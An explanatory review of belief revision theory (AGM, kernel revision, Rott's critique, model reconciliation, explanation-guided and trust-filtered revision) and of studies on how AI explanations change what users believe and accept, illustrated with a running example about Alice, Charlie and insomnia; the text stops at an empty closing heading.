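# How AI explanations change what users believe, and when users accept them

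## What happens when an AI explains something the user did not expect

Belief revision is the process of changing a belief after learning something that conflicts with it. Logicians have written theories of it since the 1980s, and psychologists have run experiments on it. Computer scientists now study it too, because AI systems explain surprising facts to people. Researchers in all three fields study which beliefs people give up after hearing an explanation and what makes them believe the explanation.

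In an example from *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024), Alice believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are worried, so she expects both to sleep badly. Then she learns that Charlie sleeps well and wants to know why. A person named Bob tells her that Charlie has a coping strategy, and that people with a coping strategy may sleep well despite their worry. An AI assistant could give Alice the same explanation.

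"Charlie is worried" is a particular fact, a belief about one case. "Worried people have insomnia" is a general rule, an if-then belief that covers many cases. Alice's belief base is the finite list of facts and rules she explicitly holds. "Charlie has insomnia" is not one of its three entries, but it follows from them, as does "Diana has insomnia".

The news about Charlie is the explanandum, the fact that the explanation has to account for. It is also an anomaly, a fact that contradicts what Alice's beliefs imply together. It does not contradict any single belief on her list, so she can deduce that something is wrong but not which belief to give up. The coping strategy is a disabling condition, a circumstance that stops a general rule from holding in some cases. Vasileiou and Yeoh point out that almost every rule about everyday events has disabling conditions. People think of these conditions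 easily.

### Four things that can change

Alice might not believe the new fact. If she suspects that Charlie sleeps badly and hides it, for example, she has nothing to explain.

She may also believe the fact but doubt the explanation, perhaps because she thinks Charlie takes sleeping pills. Acceptance means coming to believe the explanation or the answer it supports.

Alice has the most choice in how she revises her other beliefs. She can suspend the rule for Charlie and keep it for everyone else, or she can drop it altogether. She could also decide that Charlie was never worried, though this fits badly with the explanation that he sleeps well *despite* his worry. Vasileiou and Yeoh count the changes under the first two options. If Alice suspends the rule for Charlie only, she loses the belief that he has insomnia and gains two beliefs, that he does not have it and that he has a coping strategy.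 That makes three changes among the six particular beliefs she holds before or after the conversation. If she drops the rule altogether, there are four changes, because she also loses her reason for thinking that Diana has insomnia, even though nobody has told her anything about Diana. A researcher who questions Alice only about Charlie will miss this change.

Finally, Alice may change her trust in the assistant, which is her estimate of how likely it is to be right and honest. Trust and acceptance often change together, but Alice can accept a convincing explanation from a source she doesn't trust much, or doubt what an assistant tells her about Charlie even though she generally trusts it.

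Researchers often use a further term, reliance, for what a person does with advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behavior. They note that a person may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students in that position. In interviews and think-aloud sessions, the students showed low trust in AI but relied on it heavily. They showed high trust in human experts and rated them higher as sources of knowledge, but relied on them little because of social barriers. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor way to find out whether people accepted a particular explanation.

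Studies tend to measure one or two of these changes and hold the rest fixed. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave people contradictions much like Alice's. They designed the task so that participants would accept the new fact as true, and they wanted the same for the explanation in the experiments that supplied one. In one of those, they told participants that the explanation came from a trustworthy source. In each experiment, they recorded whether participants kept, discarded or altered their other beliefs. This is a good way to learn about Diana's insomnia, but it cannot show whether Alice would have believed the assistant without such an assurance.

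In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 people difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer. Most participants also saw some form of explanation. They judged whether the answer was correct, and separately rated their trust and how helpful the explanation was. The researchers did not track what else participants came to believe about the subject, but they had made half of the AI's answers wrong, so they could check whether participants were right to accept them. Explanations that argued only for the AI's answer led people to accept more of both the correct and the incorrect answers. High acceptance therefore does not show that an explanation has helped. A better measure is discrimination, meaning how much more often users accept correct AI answers than incorrect ones.

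### Minimal change and the search for an explanation

The traditional view is that Alice should change her beliefs as little as she can. Writers on the subject usually trace this view to William James's *Pragmatism*, a book of lectures from 1907. James wrote that in matters of belief "we are all extreme conservatives." When an experience strains a person's old opinions, he said, the person tries to change first one and then another, until some new idea turns up that fits the experience in with a "minimum of modification" to the old opinions.

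His example was radium, which seemed to give off heat without end and so to violate the conservation of energy. Physicists came to accept that the heat was energy already stored inside the atoms. According to James, they accepted this because it extended their old idea of energy while changing it very little. James also thought that when a fact would force people to seriously rearrange their beliefs, they mostly ignore it or abuse whoever reports it. In Alice's case, that would mean rejecting the news about Charlie, or trusting the assistant less for reporting it.

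Later authors turned the idea into a principle of minimal change, under which a person should give up no more than consistency requires. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2015), in *Domino effects in causal contradictions*, quote an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. You believe that everyone in a bank after four o'clock yesterday was an employee, and that all employees are honest. You then get compelling evidence that somebody stole money there during that time. You have to give up one of the two beliefs, but giving up both would lose information for no reason.

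The principle does not settle what counts as a small change. Vasileiou and colleagues reason that a general rule carries more information than a particular fact, so a person who wants to save information should give up "Charlie is worried" before giving up the rule. They acknowledge that either choice is equally acceptable under one classical theory. Whether Alice has changed more than she needed to therefore depends partly on which formal version of the principle is used.

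On the rival view, called explanation-guided revision, people who meet a contradiction first try to understand how it arose. The explanation they settle on then determines which beliefs they give up, even if that is more than consistency requires. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird illustrate this with a problem from an earlier experiment. The premises are that if a viper bites a person, that person dies, and that a viper bit someone who did not die. The shortest repairs are to say that viper bites are not always deadly or that there was no bite. People more often said that the victim had received an antidote or was wearing heavy clothing, neither of which the problem mentioned.

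The two views are closer than they may seem. James's "new idea" that mediates between old opinion and new fact is itself an explanation. *Explanatory reasoning*, a short summary of the research by Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and their collaborators, presents the newer findings as contradicting James, but it also allows that a revision based on an explanation may turn out to be minimal. The views differ on what happens to beliefs that are not part of the contradiction. Suppose Alice accepts what she heard about Charlie. If she changes her beliefs as little as possible, she will go on believing that Diana has insomnia, since consistency does not require her to drop that belief. If she revises them to fit an explanation, she may rewrite her rule as "worried people without a coping strategy have insomnia", and then she cannot tell whether Diana has insomnia until she finds out whether Diana has a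 coping strategy.

According to the same summary, once people have a plausible explanation, true or not, they become less likely to notice that the original statements were inconsistent.

### Why an AI would need to predict the revision

Suppose that a week later Alice asks the AI assistant why Diana keeps missing the morning meeting, and it answers that Diana is worried. The answer relies on Alice to supply the missing step, that worried people sleep badly. If she gave up that rule after hearing about Charlie, the answer explains nothing to her. The assistant would have misjudged what Alice believes because, a week earlier, it assumed that she had changed her mind only about Charlie.

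In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, Kambhampati (2019) argues that an AI system working with people needs a model of the user's goals and abilities, and of what the user believes about the system. It should use both models when it acts and when it explains. His example is a search-and-rescue robot inside a damaged building, with a human commander outside. Both start with the same map. The robot then finds debris blocking the shortest route, which the commander expects it to take. It can clear the debris with extra effort and go that way, or it can take another route and tell the commander about the obstruction. Telling the commander is an example of what Kambhampati calls model reconciliation, in which the system tells the user where their model of the task differs from its own and keeps the correction as small as it can.

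A small correction from the robot may still lead the commander to make a large revision, such as concluding that the whole map is out of date. Vasileiou and Yeoh say that most existing systems ignore this possibility and make only minimal changes to their model of the user. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) write in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* that most systems that explain through an exchange of arguments treat the user's beliefs as fixed for the whole conversation, so their later explanations may rest on beliefs the user no longer holds.

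Their alternative, Persona, starts by treating every possible state of the user's beliefs as equally likely and adjusts the probabilities after each argument. In their example, eight possible states start at 12.5% each. The system presents an argument that holds in two of them, and the user expresses moderate confidence in it. The probability of each of those two states rises to about 33.5%, and the probability of each of the other six falls to about 5.5%. Tang and colleagues tested the method on dialogues from 184 people, who debated with a chatbot whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. Persona predicted a person's views in the fourth round better when it had learned from three rounds of that person's answers than from one. However, the participants rated their confidence in each of the chatbot's arguments and chose their replies from a menu, and an ordinary assistant rarely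 gets such clear information.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested whether language models can predict how people's beliefs will change. In the study, 391 people in Britain read Reddit comments on three topics and reported their opinions before and after. Six language models then tried to reproduce each person's final opinion. When given the person's true starting opinion, five of the six showed no systematic bias in either direction, though their errors for individuals were sometimes large. When the models had to guess the starting opinion from demographic and personality data, all six failed. They also predicted too many small shifts, whereas people more often kept their original opinion and made larger changes when they did change it.

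Pohl and colleagues infer from this a risk of "simulation drift", in which each round of prediction starts from a slightly worse picture of the person than the last. Their tests covered single updates on written opinions, so drift is a reasonable worry about AI explanations rather than a measured effect. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative dialogues, also suggests that belief change is hard to predict. One model's predictions, Gemini's, correlated at about 0.41 with people's actual belief shifts. Some of the other models overestimated the change and some underestimated it.

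### Kinds of evidence

Formal theories define which revisions a given principle permits, but they cannot show which revisions people actually make. They can show, for example, that two ways of repairing Alice's beliefs both restore consistency, or that a proposed revision rule has consequences its inventor did not want.

Reasoning experiments give participants a few statements and a fact that contradicts them, with or without an explanation. Because the researchers know every belief involved, they can count the ones a participant gives up. But participants learned those beliefs only a minute earlier and have little reason to defend them.

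Researchers who study AI advice using tasks with known answers can measure how well users tell correct advice from incorrect advice, as well as how often they accept it. These experiments usually track only one belief, whether the AI's answer is right, and users often have no firm view for the answer to contradict.

Before-and-after studies first record what participants already think, and the better ones measure several things separately. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports both which side people took and how strongly they held to it. Both matter because a person can keep the same opinion and become much surer of it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant argues that experts have exaggerated a risk and that the budget they recommend is too high. Participants rate their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 and decide whether to approve the budget, so the researchers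 can identify people who lost some confidence in the experts but still approved the budget. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judge images with the help of AI recommendations. The experiment records their first belief, their revised belief and their estimate of the AI's accuracy, which is close to a measure of trust. However, it tests recommendations, and an explanation gives the user more to accept or reject.

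Interviews can show why a student relies on a system they distrust, but not how common such students are. Only studies of longer conversations can show whether a misjudged revision spoils the next explanation, and to do so they must measure the user's beliefs more than once during the conversation.

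## Formal theories of which beliefs should change

Most formal work on belief revision builds on the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had studied how legal codes change, and Gärdenfors had studied conditional sentences. AGM describes how an ideally logical person should change their beliefs, so evidence that real people do something else does not refute it. But that evidence makes AGM a poor guide for an AI system that has to predict how its user's beliefs will change.

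### The AGM theory

In AGM, a person's belief set contains everything that follows logically from what they believe. Because Alice thinks that Charlie has insomnia, her belief set also contains "Charlie or the mayor has insomnia" and countless other sentences she will never think of. This is unrealistic, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the philosopher Isaac Levi defended it by interpreting the belief set as what a person is committed to believing, not what they have in mind.

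A belief set can change in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, together with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent. AGM defines revision in terms of the other two, using a formula that logicians call the Levi identity:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here K is the belief set, p is the new belief and ¬p is its negation. The person first contracts K by ¬p, which means they stop believing ¬p, and then adds p. Alice has learned that Charlie does not have insomnia, so she must stop believing that he does before she adds the new belief.

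Contraction is the hard step, because "Charlie has insomnia" follows from two other beliefs and logic alone does not determine which one to give up. The AGM method begins with the remainders, which are the largest parts of a person's beliefs that do not imply the unwanted sentence. The method works on a short list of beliefs as well as on a full belief set. Alice's list of three has two remainders. One contains "Diana is worried" and the rule that worried people have insomnia, and the other contains "Diana is worried" and "Charlie is worried". Alice keeps whichever remainder she considers best. If she considers them equally good, she keeps only the belief they share, "Diana is worried", and gives up both the rule and "Charlie is worried".

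Logicians have proved that the revisions this method produces are exactly the ones that meet six conditions, or postulates:

- Success: the person ends up believing the new fact.
- Consistency: their new beliefs do not contradict each other, unless the new fact contradicts itself.
- Closure: they believe everything that follows from their beliefs.
- Inclusion: they believe nothing that does not follow from the old beliefs and the new fact together.
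- Vacuity: if the new fact conflicts with nothing, they lose nothing.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent facts lead to the same revision.

Recovery, one of the postulates for contraction, is the clearest attempt to build minimal change into the theory. It requires someone who gives up a belief to keep enough of their other beliefs that taking it back would restore all the old ones. The Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source tells them that she did have a child. Recovery then requires them to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, though their only evidence for either was the novel.

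AGM also needs a way to decide which beliefs to keep. Gärdenfors proposed ranking them by epistemic entrenchment, his term for how useful each belief is for inquiry and deliberation. He thought people should generally keep laws of nature over single facts, because laws explain more. If Alice ranks her beliefs this way, she keeps the rule about worried people and gives up "Charlie is worried".

However, the ranking has to come from outside the theory. In *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of how to build belief revision into software, Almeida and Casals (2026) note that AGM offers little guidance on how to get such rankings from users or data. They also point out that exact revision is co-NP-complete in the worst case, so no known algorithm stays efficient as the number of beliefs grows. An AI assistant that modeled Alice's beliefs with AGM would need her ranking of them, and would have to approximate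 the calculation if there were many.

### Kernel revision

Many logicians prefer to work with belief bases, because people hold some beliefs in their own right and others only as consequences of those. The Encyclopedia gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob holds the first in its own right and infers the second from his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Their conclusions are the same until they learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe then still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to.

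In 1994, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduced a method for removing a sentence from a belief base. A kernel is a set of beliefs that implies the unwanted sentence and has no smaller part that also implies it. To stop believing the sentence, a person must remove at least one belief from every kernel. An incision function chooses which beliefs to remove. In kernel revision, the person removes those beliefs and adds the new fact.

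Alice has one kernel for "Charlie has insomnia", made up of "Charlie is worried" and the rule about worried people. She can cut either belief, or both. Suppose she also believed that Charlie drinks coffee at midnight and that people who do so have insomnia. These two beliefs would form a second kernel. She would then have to cut something from that kernel as well, because she could still conclude from the coffee that Charlie has insomnia.

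"Diana is worried" belongs to neither kernel, so kernel revision never removes it. Kernel revision does not rank the fact about Charlie above or below the rule. This is the classical theory Vasileiou and colleagues mean when they grant that both choices are equally valid.

### Three meanings of "minimal"

A revision can be minimal in the sense that it gives up no belief unnecessarily. If Alice gives up either the rule or "Charlie is worried", she has no reason to give up the other. By this standard, giving up either one alone is minimal, but giving up both is not.

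The standard depends on how Alice stores her rule. If it is a single sentence about everyone, giving it up counts as one cut, and she also loses her belief that Diana has insomnia, because that belief depended on the rule. Logicians often replace a general rule with one rule for each person, such as "if Charlie is worried, Charlie has insomnia" and "if Diana is worried, Diana has insomnia". Alice then needs to cut only Charlie's rule. Cutting Diana's as well counts as an unnecessary loss, even though it leaves Alice with the same opinions about Charlie and Diana as giving up the general rule did.

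Another meaning is to lose the fewest consequences. If Alice gives up "Charlie is worried", she loses two beliefs about particular people, that he is worried and that he has insomnia. If she gives up the general rule, she also loses two, that Charlie has insomnia and that Diana does. The choices tie because Diana is the only other worried person Alice knows. With a third worried friend, she would lose three beliefs by giving up the rule, but still only two by giving up the fact. Giving up the fact therefore loses fewer beliefs whenever the rule covers at least two other people. Most rules people use cover many more, which supports the view of Vasileiou and colleagues that rules carry more information than facts. But Alice loses least by suspending the rule for Charlie alone, since she then gives up only the belief that he has insomnia.

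Minimal change can also mean preserving conditionals, or if-then beliefs. In work from 2002 that Vasileiou and Yeoh summarize, Gabriele Kern-Isberner argued that the AGM postulates do not adequately protect conditionals, and she set out axioms for preserving them. If Alice's rule allows no exceptions, she can preserve it only by concluding that Charlie was not worried. If she understands it as "worried people usually have insomnia", she can keep both the rule and her belief that Charlie was worried, because one worried person who sleeps well does not contradict the rule. Much of the apparent conflict between minimal change and common sense may come from translating "usually" as "always".

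### Rott's criticism

Rott argued in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* (2000) that AGM does not rest on minimal change, although its inventors and followers, including Rott himself, had often written that it does.

His main argument concerns what makes one revision smaller than another. Suppose Alice accepts that Charlie does not have insomnia. She could make a cautious revision and still believe that Diana has it, or make a sweeping one and no longer have a view about Diana. Each revision makes a change that the other does not, even though the cautious one looks smaller. The sweeping revision removes "Charlie or Diana has insomnia" from Alice's belief set, while the cautious one adds "Diana has insomnia and Charlie does not".

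Rott proved that the same thing happens with any two different revisions that accept a fact contradicting the old belief set, provided that both results are consistent and logically closed. Neither revision is smaller than the other, if "smaller" means that one set of changes lies wholly inside the other. A defender of minimal change could reply that some changes matter more than others, or that most of these compound sentences do not matter at all, but either reply needs a further theory of which beliefs matter.

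Rott also observed that when a new fact contradicts a person's beliefs, the AGM postulates for revision do not require the person to keep any of those beliefs. Alice could forget everything except that Charlie does not have insomnia, and whatever follows from it, without violating the postulates. Rott calls this an amnesic revision. The postulates require old beliefs to be kept only when the new fact is compatible with them.

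He found a similar problem with the maxim that people should give up their least entrenched beliefs. His proof uses abstract sentences, but an everyday case has the same structure. Someone believes most firmly that the bus is late whenever it rains, less firmly that it is not raining, and least firmly that the bus is late. Since she thinks it is not raining, she believes just as firmly that it is not both raining and the bus late. Then she looks outside and sees rain, so she can no longer hold both that belief and the belief that the bus is late. Under the maxim, she should give up the weaker of the two, that the bus is late. Under the standard theory, she keeps it, because it follows from the rain and her firm belief about rainy days, and she gives up the more entrenched belief instead.

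One response is to change a person's whole ranking of beliefs as little as possible when they learn a new fact. Rott replied that this goes wrong when facts arrive one after another. For example, a person believes that Barney is either French or Flemish, then learns that he is not French, and later that he is not Flemish. The most conservative revision leaves them believing that Barney is French, though they have just learned that he isn't. This happens because each new fact is ranked only as high as it must be for the person to accept it, so they give it up first when the next conflict arises. The problem matters for conversations with an AI assistant because a user may receive several corrections in a row.

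Rott was criticizing a description of AGM and took no position on whether people ought to be conservative about their beliefs. His criticism affects how to read the later work of Vasileiou and Yeoh, who call minimal change the hallmark of AGM and present their findings as a challenge to it. If Rott is right, people who give up more beliefs than they need to are not violating AGM's postulates for revision. They may be violating the stricter rules that logicians have written for belief bases, which forbid giving up a belief that played no part in the contradiction.

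### Model reconciliation

Research on robots that explain their plans uses "minimal" in yet another sense, to describe the length of the explanation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gave the first full account of model reconciliation as a mathematical problem. Its example is Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Fetch's best plan for carrying a block from one place to another is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. It needs no separate step for crouching, because tucking in the arm also lowers its body.

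A person watching thinks the robot is wasting a step, because their model of the robot lacks three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires crouching, and tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model, all of which are true in the robot's own model. It is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model, meaning that no other plan would reach the goal with less effort.

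The algorithm looks for the shortest complete explanation. It starts from the person's model, tries corrections one at a time and checks whether each makes the plan optimal. It tries larger combinations only if no smaller one is enough. For Fetch, the single correction that moving requires a tucked arm is enough. The plan then makes sense to the person, although they still don't know about crouching.

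This explanation can fail later. If the person learns that moving also requires crouching, they will wonder why the plan has no crouching step, because they still do not know that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stronger kind of explanation, called monotonic, after which no further true correction can make the plan look wrong. The shortest monotonic explanation for Fetch has two corrections, that moving requires crouching and that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch. It does not include the correction that was enough before, so the robot cannot always produce a monotonic explanation by adding to the shorter one.

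They tested the algorithms on simulated people, whose models were copies of the robot's with random parts deleted. In four problems about stacking blocks, the two models differed in ten places. The shortest complete explanations needed two or three corrections, and the shortest monotonic ones needed three to five. In four logistics problems, even the shortest complete explanations had to correct four or five of the five differences. The search also slowed as the models differed more. On one of the block problems, it took about 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

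These results show that a short explanation can be enough for an ideal listener. The method assumes that the robot has an accurate copy of the person's model, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can and makes exactly the corrections they hear. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real person might argue with the explanation instead of adopting it, but they leave that for further dialogue.

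In later work, a shorter explanation is not necessarily a better one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats length only as a first approximation of how complex an explanation is. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that there can be several shortest explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. The search also ignores any other beliefs the user might change after hearing the explanation. If Fetch's operator hears about the tucked arm and decides that she has misunderstood the whole robot, she may start to doubt things she had right.

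### Revision guided by an explanation

Vasileiou and Yeoh define explanation-guided revision as an operator, a procedure that takes a belief base B and an explanation E and returns a revised belief base.

They begin by defining an explanation. A set of sentences E explains a fact if it logically implies the fact, does not contradict itself and contains nothing superfluous. Bob's explanation of why Charlie does not have insomnia has three parts:

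- Charlie is worried.
- Charlie has a coping strategy.
- If Charlie is worried and has a coping strategy, he does not have insomnia.

"Charlie is worried" has to be there, because the last sentence applies only to worried people.

The operator first adds the explanation to Alice's beliefs. She now has six sentences: that Charlie is worried, that Diana is worried, her rule linking worry to insomnia written out once for each of them, and the two new sentences about coping. Together they imply both that Charlie has insomnia and that he does not.

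The correction kernel comes next. It contains every set of sentences, whatever its size, that Alice could remove to restore consistency without removing everything. For Alice's six sentences, there are 59 such sets. Hansson's kernels, despite the similar name, are the smallest sets of sentences that cause an inconsistency.

A selection function then chooses one of these sets, on the condition that Alice can still derive the explanandum (that Charlie does not have insomnia) from the remaining sentences. Vasileiou and Yeoh call this explanatory understanding. Only four of the 59 sets meet this condition. Alice needs all three sentences of the explanation to derive the explanandum, so she must give up the rule linking Charlie's worry to insomnia. She can keep or drop her other two beliefs, which both concern Diana.

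### Counting the changes

To compare revisions, Vasileiou and Yeoh use a measure of belief change:

D(B, B′) = |Γ(B) △ Γ(B′)| / |Γ(B) ∪ Γ(B′)|

B is the old belief base and B′ the new one. Γ(B) is the set of simple facts that follow from B, such as "Diana has insomnia" or "Charlie does not have insomnia". The numerator is the number of facts that Alice believes either before or after the revision but not both, and the denominator is the number she believes at either time. D is 0 if none of these beliefs change and 1 if all of them do.

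Dropping only Charlie's rule changes three of the six simple facts that Alice believes before or after the revision, so D is 3/6, or 0.5. Dropping Diana's rule as well changes a fourth, which raises D to 4/6, or about 0.67. Vasileiou and Yeoh work out these two cases, and their definitions also allow two larger revisions.

| What Alice gives up | What she then believes about Diana | D |
|---|---|---|
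| Charlie's rule | She is worried and has insomnia | 3/6 |
| Charlie's rule and Diana's rule | She is worried | 4/6 |
| Charlie's rule and "Diana is worried" | Nothing about her worry or sleep | 5/6 |
| Both rules and "Diana is worried" | Nothing about her worry or sleep | 5/6 |

The measure avoids Rott's objection because it leaves out compound sentences such as "Charlie or Diana has insomnia". But the score depends on which facts count as simple and on how many people are in the example.

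D also counts beliefs gained, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose Alice has heard that Charlie does not have insomnia but has no explanation yet. If she gives up "Charlie is worried" and keeps her rule, she can infer that he is *not* worried, since he would otherwise have insomnia. This new belief brings D to 4/6. If she gives up the whole rule instead, D is 3/5, so that is the smaller change. With one more worried friend, the scores become 4/8 and 4/7, and giving up the fact is the smaller change again. An example with only two people is therefore too small to settle whether giving up a rule or a fact changes less.

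### What the operator does and does not predict

Vasileiou and Yeoh prove that four postulates fully characterize their operator. Inclusion means that the revised beliefs all come from the old beliefs or the explanation. Consistency means that the revised beliefs do not contradict each other. Reversion means that if two explanations create the same correction kernel, Alice removes the same beliefs for both. Strong acceptance means that the explanandum always follows from the revised beliefs.

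None of these postulates limits how much Alice may give up. In the last row of the table, she keeps the explanation and forgets everything else, which is close to Rott's amnesic revision. The operator therefore allows Alice to change her mind only about Charlie or to abandon her rule altogether, but it does not predict which she will do. Vasileiou and Yeoh acknowledge that the outcome depends on a person's earlier beliefs, skepticism and openness to new information, and leave those influences to future work.

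The operator does firmly predict that Alice cannot resolve the contradiction by giving up "Charlie is worried". Without that fact, the explanation would no longer let her derive that he does not have insomnia. Vasileiou and Yeoh list giving it up as a possible result in one of their examples, which conflicts with their definition. It is possible only in a simpler example of theirs, where the "explanation" is just the statement that Charlie does not have insomnia. Their definition allows this as an explanation because every sentence implies itself, but it would not satisfy someone who asked why Charlie sleeps well.

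A theory of minimal change can make the same prediction about Charlie. If Alice treats the whole explanation as new information that she has to keep, the least she can give up to restore consistency is again Charlie's rule. Finding that people give up a rule after hearing about a disabling condition therefore cannot distinguish the two theories. An experiment can distinguish them by testing what people conclude about Diana, as long as they had the option of suspending the rule for Charlie alone.

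Inclusion creates a different difficulty. Alice might sensibly narrow her rule to worried people without a coping strategy, but the operator cannot produce the narrower rule because it is in neither her old beliefs nor Bob's explanation. The measure D would not reflect the benefit of the narrower rule either. Until Alice learns whether Diana has a coping strategy, D is 4/6 whether she narrows the rule or abandons it. But with the narrower rule she needs only that one fact to reach a conclusion about Diana, while without a rule she would have to start again.

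The definition of an explanation is also stricter than in ordinary speech, because an explanation must imply what it explains. Bob says that people with coping strategies *may* sleep well despite their worry, which makes Charlie's good sleep understandable but does not imply it. Vasileiou and Yeoh therefore have to change "may not have insomnia" to "do not have insomnia" in the formal version. Many everyday explanations would need the same strengthening before the operator could use them.

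Finally, strong acceptance assumes that people do not doubt the explanation, so the theory does not cover an Alice who suspects that Charlie takes sleeping pills or is hiding his insomnia. Other researchers do not always give new information priority. In *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (2024), Rago and Martinez consider the reverse situation, in which people correct the rules that explain an AI classifier's decisions. They propose that a developer's corrections should override the existing rules, that corrections from a group of evaluators should have the same priority as those rules, and that corrections from users of a finished product should have lower priority. An earlier operator by Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari, which Vasileiou and Yeoh describe as the closest to their own, also allows a person to reject the explanation and the fact it was meant to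 explain.

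## Formal theories of when an explanation should be believed

Under the success postulate of the AGM theory of belief revision, a person believes whatever new information they receive. If Bob tells Alice that Charlie does not have insomnia, she believes him, and the theory only describes which earlier beliefs she gives up to stay consistent. This is reasonable if she trusts Bob completely, but otherwise she first has to decide whether to believe him, and the postulate leaves out that decision.

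The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success, which requires a person to believe the new information they receive, the most controversial of the six basic postulates for revision. Under this postulate, a person given a self-contradictory statement ends up believing everything, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. A person may also find a consistent statement so implausible that nothing could make them believe it. Alice might reject Bob's news that Charlie sleeps well because she doubts Bob, or because the news conflicts with something she holds very firmly. She could also stop believing that Charlie has insomnia without starting to believe that he sleeps well, and wait for better evidence.

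### An operator that can reject the explanation

*Explanations, belief revision and defeasible reasoning* (Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari, 2002) proposed a form of belief revision without the success postulate, in which a person who hears something that contradicts their beliefs asks for an explanation before deciding whether to accept it. *Non Prioritized Answer Set Revision*, by Simari and Falappa, gives the example of someone who believes that all felines can climb and that Moebius is a feline. Another person says that Moebius cannot climb and, when asked why, replies that Moebius is a cat, that he is hurt, and that hurt cats cannot climb.

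An explanation has to meet the three conditions that Vasileiou and Yeoh later used and a fourth, that at least part of it does not follow from the fact being explained. The fourth condition rules out explaining Charlie's good sleep by repeating that he sleeps well.

The operator adds the explanation to the person's beliefs and then removes something from each kernel, as Hansson's method does, but it treats old and new sentences alike. Vasileiou and Yeoh apply it to Alice. Her beliefs and Bob's explanation form a single kernel of four sentences, so she can restore consistency by giving up any one of them.

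| What Alice gives up | What she then believes about Charlie |
|---|---|
| Her rule that if he is worried, he has insomnia | He is worried, has a coping strategy and does not have insomnia |
| "Charlie is worried" | He has a coping strategy and is not worried, but she has no view about his sleep |
| "Charlie has a coping strategy" | He is worried, has insomnia and has no coping strategy |
| Bob's rule that if he is worried and has a coping strategy, he does not have insomnia | He is worried and has a coping strategy, but has insomnia anyway |

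Alice accepts the explanandum, the claim being explained, only in the first row. In the last row she accepts the part of the explanation about the coping strategy but rejects the explanandum. Vasileiou and Yeoh's own explanation-guided operator excludes the last three outcomes. The older operator is stricter in one respect, though, because it never removes a belief about Diana.

To choose among these outcomes, Alice must compare Bob's explanation with what she already believes. In Simari and Falappa's theory, she does this by constructing counter-explanations, the smallest sets of her beliefs that conflict with the explanation. Here the counter-explanation is that Charlie is worried and that worry gives him insomnia. If Bob's explanation is better, she adopts it and gives up at least part of the counter-explanation. Otherwise she changes nothing. But Simari and Falappa don't define what makes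 one explanation better than another, so their theory allows Alice to reject an explanation but doesn't specify when she should.

*Belief Dynamics and Defeasible Argumentation in Rational Agents*, by Falappa, García and Simari, presents a later version of the operator that discards less. Someone who believes that all metals are solid and then learns that mercury is a liquid metal gives up the strict rule but can keep a tentative version, to use whenever no stronger argument defeats it. Alice could likewise keep a tentative rule about worry and still expect Diana to sleep badly.

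### Trust that covers only some subjects

People rarely trust a source about everything. *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018) describes a patient who sees a doctor because she has trouble breathing. The doctor tells her she has a viral infection in her throat, and adds that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. She has good reason to believe the diagnosis but little reason to believe the remark about the jewel.

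In Booth and Hunter's model, a person filters a report through her trust in its source before she revises her beliefs. For example, a doctor might tell a patient that she is sick and that the jewel she is wearing is fake. She trusts him to tell sickness from health, but not diamonds from glass. She therefore widens his report to include every situation that she does not trust him to tell apart from the one he described, which leaves only the claim that she is sick. She then picks the situation she finds most plausible among those that fit this claim. Since she already believed that the jewel was a diamond, she concludes that she is sick and is wearing a diamond.

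This procedure would give the same result as ordinary AGM revision if she trusted the doctor on every subject. If she trusted him on none, nothing he said would change her beliefs.

Alice might trust an AI assistant about sleep research but not about Charlie's private life. She would then accept its claim that people with coping strategies sleep well despite their worry, but ignore its claim that Charlie has such a strategy. She would have a general rule that may be true, but no explanation of why Charlie sleeps well.

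In this model, trust within a subject is all or nothing, and no rule lowers it after an absurd diagnosis. *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2023) presents a software tool that raises or lowers trust in a source based on the accuracy of its past reports. Somebody must check whether those reports were accurate, which users of an AI assistant often cannot do.

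### Judging the explanation and the source together

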